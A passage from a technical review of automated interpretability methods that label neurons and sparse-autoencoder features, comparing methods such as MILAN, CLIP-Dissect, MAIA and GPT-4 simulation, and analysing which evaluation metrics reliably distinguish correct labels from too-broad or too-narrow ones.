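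On networks left out of its training, MILAN agreed with human descriptions better than Network Dissection did, scoring 0.31 to 0.38 on BERTScore, a measure of text similarity, compared with 0.21 to 0.25. MILAN made some odd mistakes, such as calling brass instruments noodle dishes and missing the cupcakes for a unit that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes. Hernandez and colleagues call the comparison with human descriptions a sanity check, which seems right, since those descriptions are also based only on top images. *CoSy* (2024) notes that MILAN's reliance on a collection of human descriptions limits its use on tasks outside that collection.

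Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, managed without human descriptions. They used CLIP, a pair of networks that convert images and texts into lists of numbers, trained so that an image and its caption get similar lists. Their method has three steps:

1. Calculate CLIP's similarity between every image in a collection and every word in a list.
2. Record the neuron's activation on each image, averaged over the whole picture.
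3. Choose the word whose similarities best match the neuron's activations, giving most weight to the images that activate it strongly.

CLIP-Dissect still chooses labels from a list, here 20,000 common English words, but adding a word is easy because nobody has to outline the concept in thousands of images. It labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in four minutes.

Oikarinen and Weng checked the labels on output neurons, whose correct names are the classes they stand for. For a network trained on scenes, CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 58% of the 267 neurons tested, compared with 44% for Network Dissection. The results depended heavily on the list of candidate labels. On a network trained on ImageNet, the average similarity between label and class name was 0.53 with a list of common words and 0.97 with a list of the class names. Output neurons are an easy case because training pushes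 each of them to match a named class, whereas hidden neurons have no official names. In Oikarinen and Weng's own evaluation of 500 randomly chosen neurons, 65.5% of the labels were a good match.

Averaging a neuron's activation over the picture also discards where in the picture it occurred. If a neuron responds to grass and most of the grassy photographs show cows, CLIP-Dissect has little basis for choosing "grass" over "cow".

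### Agents that run their own experiments

A researcher who suspected that mistake would look for images of grass without cows. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, an agent that automates this step. MAIA uses GPT-4V, a model that accepts both images and text, to write and run small Python programs. It often starts with the 15 ImageNet photographs that most strongly activate a neuron. It can then generate images from a text prompt or edit existing ones, and measure how strongly they activate the neuron. To find out whether a neuron responds to bow ties or to the pets wearing them, MAIA can generate images of a pet and a child, each wearing a bow tie. It can also add antelope horns to a horse, a combination that photograph collections are unlikely to include.

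Rott Shaham and colleagues compared MAIA's labels with those from MILAN and from human experts who used MAIA's tools. GPT-4 turned each label into seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron and seven for unrelated images, for a pool of 42 prompts per neuron. For each label, another copy of GPT-4 picked the seven prompts in the pool that matched it best and the seven that matched it least. An image generator made the images, and the researchers measured the neuron's average activation on each group.

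Pooling the prompts helps expose incomplete labels. If a neuron responds to trains and dogs but one method labels it "trains", a dog prompt from another method may end up among the supposedly unrelated images and activate the neuron. The test can't detect an omission that all three methods share, because the pool would contain no dogs. MAIA did better than MILAN on all three vision models and often matched the human experts.

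Rott Shaham and colleagues report that MAIA still needed human guidance to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions from small samples. According to MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, earlier text-only agents of this kind had similar trouble, failing to accurately describe almost half of the functions in a benchmark with known answers.

The method is also expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that labeling 100 neurons of a ResNet-50 with MAIA cost about $65, even with a cheaper model than GPT-4V. About 10 of the neurons got no label on the first run. At that price, labeling 300,000 neurons would cost nearly $200,000.

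### GPT-4 explains and simulates GPT-2

300,000 is roughly the number of neurons that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, labelled in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. They used GPT-4 both to write the labels and to test them. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure, which works like this for each neuron:

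1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. Give GPT-4 these passages as a list of tokens, each with its activation, and ask for a short label.
3. Give a second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, the label and some passages without activations. It predicts the neuron's activation on every token.
4. Score the label by the correlation between the predicted activations $s_t$ and the real ones $a_t$:

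$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2 \, \sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

Here $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{a}$ are averages over the tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and a score of 0 means the two have no linear relationship. Most neurons activate rarely, so a small random sample of passages might contain no activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore scored labels on a mixture of top-activating and random passages.

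OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the work that the "vast majority" of the labels scored poorly. Human-written labels were better than GPT-4's, and scores fell in later layers and in larger models. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) counted about 1,700 labels that scored at least 0.8, or roughly 1 in 180 of the 307,200 neurons. They found that even these labels often predict a neuron's activation wrongly.

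Bills and colleagues got much higher scores by changing the unit instead of the label. They started with a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 label it, adjusted the direction so that its activations correlated better with the simulator's predictions, and repeated the process. The resulting directions averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Because the procedure adjusts each direction to fit its label, these scores are weaker evidence for labelling directions than they appear. They are also not evidence that GPT-2 XL itself uses the directions.

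They also proposed a score that does involve the network's output. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's predictions for the next token change:

$$1 - \frac{\text{average change with simulated activations}}{\text{average change with the neuron fixed at its mean}}$$

A score of 1 means the simulated activations work as well as the real ones, and 0 means they work no better than a constant. This score takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

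In an example from OpenAI's announcement, a neuron that activates on full stops could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or adding one to a count of sentences. The label "full stops" would score equally well in both cases, because the score measures only how well the label correlates with the neuron's activations. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the rest of the network does with the activation.

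### Labels for millions of SAE features

Sparse autoencoders made the cost of simulation a bigger problem. Paulo and colleagues estimate in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) that the SAEs for a large model could easily have hundreds of millions of features to label. Their project's write-up from EleutherAI, a research organisation, describes two cheaper tests that replace simulation. In both, a language model gives yes-or-no answers instead of a number for every token.

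**Detection** tests a label by giving it to the scoring model with a few passages and having the model predict which ones activate the feature. For each feature, EleutherAI used 50 passages that activate it (five from each tenth of its activation range) and 20 random passages that don't.

**Fuzzing** tests whether the label identifies the right words within a passage. Every passage activates the feature, but some have the activating tokens marked and others random tokens. The scoring model decides which markings are correct.

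For a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word 'stop'" is too broad and has low precision, because the feature doesn't activate on most uses of the word. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow and has low recall, because it misses every activation after "won't". EleutherAI reports the average of two accuracies, one on activating passages and one on non-activating passages. Plain accuracy would be misleading, since a scoring model that always answered "yes" in detection would be right 50 times out of 70.

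At July 2024 prices, testing a million features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $2,540 by detection or fuzzing and $96,000 by simulation. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score, so the two cheaper methods measure something similar to simulation but can't replace it exactly.

Both tests had weaknesses. Detection uses random passages as negatives, and a random passage is unlikely to contain the word "stop", so the label "the word 'stop'" could pass even though it is too broad. Fuzzing should be harder, but the scoring model mostly failed to spot the wrong markings. EleutherAI also had a language model write ten sentences to fit each label, and for a significant fraction of labels the sentences did not activate the feature. This could be because the model wrote poor examples or because the labels left out necessary context.

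### How the strongest examples mislead

Many of these methods write labels from a unit's strongest activations:

| Method | What the labelling model receives |
|---|---|
| MILAN | Top 15 images, with regions highlighted |
| CLIP-Dissect | Activations on all images, weighted towards the strongest |
| MAIA | Usually the top 15 images, then images of its own choosing |
| Bills and colleagues | Top 20 passages, with an activation for every token |

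Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, had already shown that a neuron's strongest examples can badly mislead. For neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, the strongest examples from each of three text collections suggested a clear label, but the three labels were different. The sentences that activated it most among questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events. Those from a collection of novels described people pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of pockets and cases.

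To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues ran BERT on about 625,000 sentences from four corpora. Annotators looked for a pattern in each group of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were those that activated a neuron most strongly or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 groups for neurons, but in only 4 of 29 random groups. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four corpora.

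The BERT study also tested random directions. Both annotators found a pattern in 27 of 33 groups of ten sentences, about the same rate as for neurons, so a pattern in ten sentences is poor evidence that a neuron is special. In the rotation experiment on AlexNet, random directions matched far fewer concepts than the original channels did. One of many differences between the studies is that the AlexNet comparison used activations on the whole annotated collection, while the BERT annotators saw ten sentences per group.

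Bolukbasi and colleagues trace much of the illusion to how BERT arranges sentences in its activation space. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic. Each corpus also occupies its own region, so each has a different group of neighbours at the far end of the same direction. In most comparisons between two corpora, the ranges of a neuron's top ten activations did not overlap, so the top sentences from one corpus activated the neuron only moderately compared with those from the other.

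The same thing can happen with a unit that responds to several simple properties. Suppose a unit's activation rises by 1 for each of three things in a sentence: a question mark, a person's name and a quotation. Each occurs in 10% of sentences, independently of the others. In a corpus of 160,000 sentences, about 160 have all three, so the top ten will all look like "questions about something a named person said". But the unit fires on 27% of sentences, and the label fits fewer than 1 in 250 of those. In a corpus with no questions, the top sentences would have only a name and a quotation, and the unit would get a different label.

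One remedy is to also show the labelling model weaker examples. For features of GPT-2, EleutherAI found that labels written from the top examples were too narrow, and labels written from examples across the whole activation range scored better. But Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* that weak activations can make the interpretation ambiguous, and EleutherAI also found them harder to explain. If a label fits only the strong activations, it should include that restriction, because otherwise a reader will assume that "chair" applies whenever the unit fires.

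### Vague words

A labelling model can write an unclear label even when it has good examples. Huang and colleagues give the example "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which could mean that the neuron activates only on periods, or that it also activates on question marks but less often. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". The phrase also appears in labels for SAE features. On Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page, which applies the method of Bills and colleagues to these features, one label begins "terms and contexts related to small and medium-sized enterprises".

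How a label is read can decide whether it passes a test. Suppose a text mentions pizza 50 times and other food 450 times, and the unit fires on 45 of the pizza mentions and 5 of the others. If the label means pizza, the unit fires on 45 of the 50 mentions it covers, a precision of 0.9. If the label means all food, the unit fires on 50 of 500, a precision of 0.1. Someone defending the label can use the narrow reading to explain why the unit doesn't fire on pasta and the broad one to explain why it fires on lasagne.

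Huang and colleagues suggest writing labels in a programming language instead. A program that checks whether the current token is a full stop gives a definite answer for every input, so nobody can dispute what counts as an error. They accept that a restricted form of English might also work, but readers would need training to interpret it, so an existing formal language may be better.

This proposal seems strongest for labels about spelling, punctuation and grammar. A rule like "store the subject's number until its verb" is easier to test once someone has written down what changes the stored value and when. The proposal helps less with "chair", because a program that recognises chairs needs an image classifier, which makes its own errors. A formal label can also be a poor one. Mu and Andreas's formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" is unambiguous, but it does not mention the vertical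 rails in the pictures. In many cases it would be enough to add a few examples that should make the unit fire and a few near misses that should not.

### Labels that use outputs, and several labels per unit

Some units have no clear pattern in their inputs. EleutherAI describes an SAE feature in Pythia, a small open language model, that activates on prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation. A labelling model could not find a pattern in these tokens. After it received a list of the tokens that the feature makes more likely to come next ("her", "she", "herself" and similar words), it wrote a new label about female pronouns.

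The list comes from a simple calculation. If $d_i$ is the feature's direction and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the model's final activations into a score for each possible next token, then

$$W_U\, d_i$$

shows how much the feature directly raises or lowers each token's score. This leaves out any effect that passes through later layers, so it works best for features near the output. A label about outputs also needs a different test. Detection and fuzzing ask which inputs activate the feature, and "promotes female pronouns" makes no prediction about that. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) tested labels on both sides, Feldhus and Kopf report, by comparing activations on different inputs and by intervening on the unit to see how the output changes.

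Neuronpedia, a public site for feature labels, now combines both kinds of evidence. For a feature of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, it gave the labelling model the tokens and passages with the strongest activations, along with the promoted tokens. The activating tokens were fragments such as "wydd" and "achta", the passages mentioned Welsh, Breton and Irish, and the promoted tokens included "Cym" and "Gael". The labelling model labelled the feature as "detecting or generating" text about Celtic languages and cultures. The evidence agrees unusually well here, but detecting and generating are separate claims, since a feature might activate on Welsh place names without making the model any more likely to write Welsh.

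For another Gemma 3 feature, the labelling model's candidates included "famous titles, first word" and "famous book and movie titles", according to Neuronpedia. In "The Silence of the Lambs", the feature should activate near the start of the title if the narrower label is right, and throughout the title if the broader one is. Fuzzing could distinguish between them by marking different words of the same title. Both Gemma labels started from the strongest examples, so they also need testing on weaker ones.

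A polysemantic unit, which responds to unrelated things, needs more than one label. In 2025, Kopf and colleagues developed a method that allows several labels for each neuron or SAE feature. Feldhus and Kopf note that the team also asked people to rate whether units had one meaning or several. Several labels can describe a polysemantic unit more accurately than one vague phrase that covers everything. But each additional label makes it easier to account for any activation after the fact, so each one needs its own test.

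### Testing a label before accepting it

Ji and colleagues put such a test into the labelling procedure itself. Their method, which they published in March 2026, has three stages:

1. **Select.** Keep only neurons whose strong activations stand out, measured by the ratio between the 99th percentile and the median. Collect the top 20 images for each and crop them to the region that activates the neuron.
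2. **Hypothesise.** Sort the cropped images into clusters of similar pictures, and use CLIP to choose two labels for each cluster.
3. **Verify.** Generate new images from each label and measure how often they strongly activate the neuron.

For neuron 162 in a ResNet-18, the top images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat", and did not show which label was wrong. Images generated from the beard label activated the neuron only 26% of the time, compared with 98% for images generated from the coat label.

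In a ResNet-50, 86% of the images generated from Ji and colleagues' labels activated the labeled neurons, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect and 46% for MILAN. Part of this advantage arises because the method removes labels that fail on generated images, and the comparison uses the same measure. On output neurons, where the correct names are known, the method did about as well as CLIP-Dissect.

The measure also covers precision but not recall. Neuron 162 might fire on many things besides curly coats. The generated pictures can also introduce correlated features, since a picture of a curly coat will probably contain a dog. A picture of a curly wig would be a better test. Ji and colleagues' test, which they call an intervention, changes the input, so it provides no evidence that later layers use the neuron.

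Other recent work tests labels less strictly. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) describes labels written from only five top examples, under instructions to be specific and not to hedge. A language model then checks each label against held-out activating examples and random others, which gives an F1 score, a single number combining precision and recall. The instructions reduce vague wording, but five examples rarely justify much specificity. An overly broad label, like the one for "stop", can also pass a test that uses random negatives.

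*AnyBottle* (October 2026) uses MAIA to label SAE features in vision models, with up to 25 rounds of experiments. The agent can look for counterexamples itself, which helps because random negatives seldom provide them. But its instructions recommend only one to three images or edits at a time and tell it to stop when it is confident, so the small samples and confirmation bias that Rott Shaham and colleagues warned about remain risks.

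## Measuring how well a label predicts activation

The methods described so far score their labels in ways that are hard to compare. Network Dissection reports IoU, Bills and colleagues a correlation, EleutherAI an average of two accuracies, and Rott Shaham and colleagues the average activation on generated images. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that nearly all such scores come from the same calculation with different settings. They rewrote the evaluations from 19 studies in one form, which they call NeuronEval, then tested 18 metrics and found that most could not reliably tell a correct label from a clearly worse one.

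### One calculation with four choices

The calculation starts with a collection of $n$ inputs. The activation vector $a$ lists the unit's activation on each input. The concept vector $c$ lists the probability that each input shows the labelled concept, or simply 1 for yes and 0 for no. A metric $M$ compares the two vectors and gives a score:

$$a_i = f(x_i), \qquad c_i = P(\text{concept} \mid x_i), \qquad s = M(a, c)$$

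Metrics such as IoU need yes-or-no values in both vectors, so they also depend on the firing threshold.

Four choices define an evaluation: the metric, the source of the concept vector, the granularity (whether each entry represents a whole input, a pixel or a token) and the test data.

| Evaluation | Metric | Source of the concept vector | Granularity | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection's formula | IoU | Human annotations | Pixel | Broden |
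| Network Dissection's human raters | Roughly recall | Votes | Whole image | Each unit's top images |
| Bills and colleagues | Correlation | GPT-4's predictions | Token | Top and random passages |
| Rott Shaham and colleagues | Difference in average activation | Prompts for an image generator | Whole image | Generated images |

GPT-4's simulated activations fit this scheme because, when rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they estimate where the concept is present. Separating the choices also makes it easier to see where an evaluation goes wrong. For example, Broden has no label for horizontal lines, and changing the metric would not fix this because the problem is in the source of the concept vector. The test data should exclude any inputs that helped to produce the label, since including them would inflate its score.

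Human votes on a unit's strongest images measure only recall. Raters accepted 71% of Network Dissection's conv5 labels, which is roughly a recall figure. In 2025 Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no human study that had used a metric they consider reliable. The main obstacle is cost, because IoU requires votes on the whole collection, most of it unrelated to the label, while recall requires votes only on the images that make the unit fire.

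### A unit that fires on pets

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with six images, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A hypothetical unit fires on the dogs and the cat, so its activation vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The concept vector for "dog" is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the one for "animal" is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1).

| Label | Images it covers | Covered images that make the unit fire | Recall | Precision | IoU |
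|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 2 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Pet | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

"Pet" is the right label, but "animal" has the same perfect recall. Recall depends only on the three images on which the unit fires, and all three show animals. Making a label broader can never lower its recall, so "physical object" would also score 1.

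Precision has the opposite fault. It is computed only over the images the label covers, and the unit fires on every dog and every cat, so "dog", "cat" and "pet" all score 1. Of the three metrics, only IoU gives "pet" the highest score with no ties, because its denominator includes both the images the label covers and the images that make the unit fire.

### Removing and adding concept labels

Real units rarely have an ordered set of labels, from narrow ones like "dog" to broad ones like "animal". Oikarinen and colleagues therefore simulate labels that are too narrow or too broad by randomly editing the concept vector.

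The missing-labels test takes the concept vector for a unit's correct label and changes each 1 to a 0 with probability one half, to mimic a label that covers only about half of what it should. The extra-labels test changes randomly chosen 0s to 1s until the vector has about twice as many 1s, to mimic a label that is too broad. A good metric should give a lower score after either change. Oikarinen and colleagues count the share of units whose score falls by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. To pass, a metric needs that share to exceed 90% in both tests, on real units and also on simulated units that match their concept perfectly.

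The real units came from eight settings. They included output and hidden neurons of image classifiers, directions that a linear probe had learned for features of birds, and the output neurons of two GPT-2 models. The averages for most of the metrics in common use were:

| Metric | Score falls when labels are missing | Score falls when there are extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99% | 99.9% | Yes |
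| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | Yes |
| F1 | 94% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 94% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | No |
| Precision | 46% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | No |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | No |
| Inverse AUC | 53% | 99.99% | No |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | No |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 88% | 60% | No |

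Only the first five metrics pass. Pearson correlation is the formula that Bills and colleagues used, applied here to a uniform sample of inputs. Cosine similarity is the same formula without subtracting the averages. AUPRC is the area under a curve of precision against recall, which one draws by moving the cut-off above which an input counts as showing the concept. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it carries the same information as IoU:

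$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \cdot \mathrm{IoU}}{1 + \mathrm{IoU}}$$

F1 and IoU always rank labels in the same order. Results for two other metrics were inconclusive. One, a version of the score that MILAN and CLIP-Dissect use to choose labels, passed with some settings and failed with others.

A randomly enlarged concept is an unrealistic substitute for a broader category such as "animal", so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests with real categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. They replaced each ImageNet class with the next broader category, or a broad category with its largest subclass. Several percentages changed a lot, but the five metrics that had passed still did well and the common alternatives still fell short.

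### Why rare concepts cause the failures

Most of these metrics work when the concept is common. In the simulations, every metric except recall could usually detect extra labels when the unit fired on nearly half of the inputs. Many of these metrics fail when the unit fires rarely, as SAE features do by design.

Suppose a unit fires on 100 images out of 100,000 and the correct label covers exactly those 100. One label is too narrow and covers only 50 of them, and another is too broad and covers all 100 plus 100 others.

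| Metric | Correct label | Too narrow | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.9998 | 0.75 |

Accuracy is the share of all images on which the label and the unit agree. The unit is silent on 99,900 images, and even a bad label correctly predicts silence on nearly all of them. Balanced accuracy is meant to correct for this by averaging the accuracy on images that make the unit fire and the accuracy on images that don't. This lowers the narrow label's score, because that label misses half of the images that make the unit fire. But it barely lowers the broad label's score, because that label's 100 mistakes are all on images where the unit is silent, and they make up only 0.1% of those images. Inverse balanced accuracy groups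 the images by whether they show the concept, so it penalizes the broad label but barely penalizes the narrow one.

AUC fails in the same way as balanced accuracy. It is the probability that the concept value is higher on a random input where the unit fires than on a random input where it is silent, counting ties as half. Few of the silent inputs are wrongly labeled, so a randomly drawn silent input is seldom one of them.

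EleutherAI's score for SAE features is a balanced accuracy, which explains why the overly broad label "the word 'stop'" could pass. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports accuracy separately for activating and non-activating texts. It labels the features of crosscoders, relatives of the SAE that can read several layers at once, and has GPT-4o predict from each label which texts activate the feature. On average, the predictions were right for at least 88% of the texts in each group. A label for a rare feature can reach these accuracies and still have low precision. If a feature activates on 100 of 100,000 texts, a label with both accuracies at 88% correctly picks out 88 of them and wrongly picks out about 12,000 others, so its precision is below 0.01.

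The way inputs are sampled can also make a good metric fail. Pearson correlation passes both tests on a uniform sample, but it fails the extra-labels test when half of the inputs are the unit's strongest and half are random. Bills and colleagues scored their labels on such a mixture. In the example above, a random sample of 25 images has only about a 2.5% chance of including any of the 100 images that the broad label wrongly covers. Weighting the sampled inputs can correct the bias on average, but it can't help when the sample contains no mistakes. *NeuronScope* (2026) scores labels for language-model neurons by their correlation on held-out data, which is sound if those data don't over-represent strong activations.

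### Scores from generated images

Metrics that don't penalize overly narrow labels are especially common in work with generated images. An image counts as showing the concept if it was generated from the label, and ordinary photographs serve as controls. But some of the photographs may also show the concept without being marked as such in the concept vector. A metric that penalizes these missing labels would give a correct label a lower score because of a flaw in the data. Researchers therefore tend to use metrics that are unaffected by missing labels, which also means that overly narrow labels go unpenalized.

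*LINE* (2026) still evaluates labels by the two scores from the CoSy benchmark. One is inverse AUC, the probability that a generated image activates the neuron more than a control photograph does. The other is the mean activation difference:

$$\frac{\text{average on generated images} - \text{average on control images}}{\text{standard deviation on control images}}$$

If a neuron fires equally on all dogs, both scores will rate the labels "black poodle" and "dog" about the same. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) warns that average activation on generated images doesn't measure specificity either, since a neuron may fire strongly on many prompts. It adds a comparison with random images, which can show that a neuron fires on everything but not that "black poodle" is too narrow a label.

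As one remedy, Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated inputs and recall on real ones, then combining the two into F1. A generator is useful here because it can supply many examples of a concept that almost never appears in a photograph collection. Measuring recall still requires a person or another model to identify what the real inputs show.

### What a passing metric can still get wrong

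A good metric must pass both tests, but Oikarinen and colleagues make clear that passing them is not enough. Cosine similarity passes, but its value depends on the unit's average activation. When they added 1 to every activation in a model trained on birds, cosine similarity's score for matching neurons with their correct labels fell from 0.90 to 0.04, according to the table in their appendix. The shift has no functional meaning, because changing the next layer's biases could cancel it. Pearson correlation was unaffected, which is a good reason to prefer it.

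The pass mark is also an average, which can hide weak results. For the output neurons of one network trained on scenes, F1 and IoU fell in only 57% of the missing-labels trials, probably because the threshold let the units fire on very few images. Suppose 1,000 images show a concept and the unit fires on ten of them and on nothing else. The IoU is 10/1,000, or 0.0100. If half of the labels go missing, including those on five of the ten images, the IoU becomes 5/505, or 0.0099, so a label that has lost half of its coverage scores almost the same. This affects Network Dissection, whose units are active on only 0.5% of positions while many concepts cover far more. For such units, IoU is good at detecting labels that are too broad, but not labels that are too narrow.

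Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the metrics on units with known functions, mostly the output neurons of classifiers. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate label and checked whether the correct pairs scored highest. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, Pearson correlation averaged 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, and F1 and IoU both 0.81. Precision averaged 0.80, although it fails the missing-labels test.

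A metric's score seems to depend heavily on the candidate labels. For one ImageNet classifier whose candidate labels were the 1,000 class names, recall scored 0.999. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 400 broader categories, both as labels and as units, recall fell to 0.08, while correlation fell only from 1.00 to 0.94. A metric can score well when all the wrong labels are unrelated classes but fail once they include near misses. Hidden units may differ from output neurons in ways that change the ranking of metrics, so these results are only moderate evidence that correlation is the best metric for hidden units.

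NeuronEval covers only labels that describe which inputs activate a unit. Oikarinen and colleagues consider it equally important to measure how the unit affects the output.

### Testing GPT-4's best labels

Huang and colleagues had already found a large gap between the popular simulation score and a more careful count. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose GPT-4 labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8. They treated each label as a claim that the neuron fires on everything the label covers and on nothing else, and they counted any activation above zero as firing.

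They built a separate set of sentences for each half of the claim:

- To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that the label covers and write a sentence around each. They then checked whether the neuron fired on them.
- To measure recall, they searched a large collection of text for words on which the neuron fires. GPT-3.5 judged whether the label covers those words.

Huang and colleagues checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid and removed the incorrect and ambiguous ones. The labels had an average precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. When the researchers paired neurons with labels at random, F1 was 0.00, so the labels contain information about the neurons. But the neurons did not fire on about a third of the examples their labels covered, and half of the words they fired on were outside the label.

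The zero threshold partly explains the low recall, because it makes the test count weak activations as well as strong ones. Bills and colleagues claimed only that a label with a score above 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activations. The threshold can't explain the low precision of 0.64, because raising it would have made fewer examples count as firing and could only have lowered that figure.

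Among these 300 labels, F1 had a correlation of about −0.1 with GPT-4's own score. The score therefore can't separate good labels from bad ones near the top of its range, which is where someone would look for labels to trust. It may still be useful in general, because all 300 labels scored between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation within such a narrow range is usually weaker than one across the whole range.

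Some of the errors suggest better labels. One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class but not on "Thursday" at the start of a sentence. Huang and colleagues found that it also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and that the days it missed did not follow "on". The preceding word may affect its activation as much as the day of the week does. Another neuron had a label about small or minor changes. When they replaced words like "negligible" with opposites like "drastic", the neuron's activations had a similar distribution, so "the size of a change" would probably be a better label. They inspected 100 labels with recall errors and found at least six where the neuron fired on opposites. More often, the neuron fired on a coherent group of inputs unrelated to the label, as one would expect from a polysemantic unit.

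Huang and colleagues also asked whether the labels describe groups of neurons better than single ones. They trained a linear probe to predict the labelled concept from several neurons with similar labels, and compared it with a probe on randomly chosen neurons:

| Neurons in the probe | Neurons with similar labels, F1 | Random neurons, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
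| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The score rises with more neurons, but most of the improvement does not depend on the labels. With 16 neurons, picking them at random works almost as well. These results are only about when the neurons fire. Huang and colleagues ran a separate intervention test to see whether the model uses those neurons.

### The unit that fires only on "2000"

A simple case shows how a label can have a near-perfect simulation score and a precision of only 0.5. Imagine a neuron that fires on "2000" and nothing else, with the label "2000 and 2001". Huang and colleagues describe the GPT-4 score as using ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones. The strongest passages all contain "2000", so the label predicts them correctly. The error only appears if one of the random passages happens to contain "2001". If a share $q$ of passages contain it, the probability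 of this is

$$1 - (1 - q)^5 \approx 5q$$

If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the score has only about a 0.5% chance of revealing the error. Finding at least one such passage with 95% probability would take about 3,000 random passages. Sampling from the label is far more efficient. If someone lists examples of "2000 and 2001", about half of them will contain "2001", the neuron won't activate on those, and the precision will be about 0.5.

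This test only finds errors among the words the label covers. If the neuron also fired on "pizza", a list of years would not reveal it, and the researcher would have to search ordinary text for words on which the neuron fires. Huang and colleagues therefore needed two sets of sentences.

### How many inputs a label needs

Even with a good metric, a label may score highest by luck, because the score comes from a limited collection of inputs and the search may compare thousands of candidates. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how large this effect can be. They point out that labeling a unit is roughly the reverse of training a network, because it searches for a human concept that matches a given unit rather than a network that matches human labels. Results from learning theory that limit the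 gap between a network's performance on its training data and on new data therefore apply to labels as well.

Let $C$ be the set of candidate labels, $\hat{s}(c)$ the score of label $c$ on the test collection, and $s(c)$ the score it would have on unlimited data from the same source. Yan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every candidate satisfies

$$|\hat{s}(c) - s(c)| \le r$$

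When the metric is accuracy and the collection has $n$ inputs,

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The winning label may have scored too high by up to $r$ and the best label too low by up to $r$, so the winner's true score is at most $2r$ below the best label's true score. The proof assumes a finite list of candidates and inputs drawn independently from one source.

With Broden's 1,197 concepts, 10,000 images and a 95% guarantee, $r$ is about 0.023. Extending the list to 20,000 words raises $r$ by only 12%, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. For IoU, however, $n$ has to be the number of inputs that show the concept or make the unit fire. If only 100 of the 10,000 images do, $r$ is about 0.23, and the winner's IoU could be 0.46 below the best label's, which is too large an error for choosing between labels whose IoU is 0.05 or 0.15. Typical errors are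 smaller than this worst-case bound, but it shows why a large collection can still be too small for a rare concept.

Yan and colleagues also simulated a concept that appears in one input in 1,000. Estimating AUC and precision took far more data than estimating recall and IoU. (They define precision and recall the other way round from this report.) Accuracy took the least data because it is close to 1 for almost any label for a rare concept, good or bad, so the small data requirement is no reason to use it.

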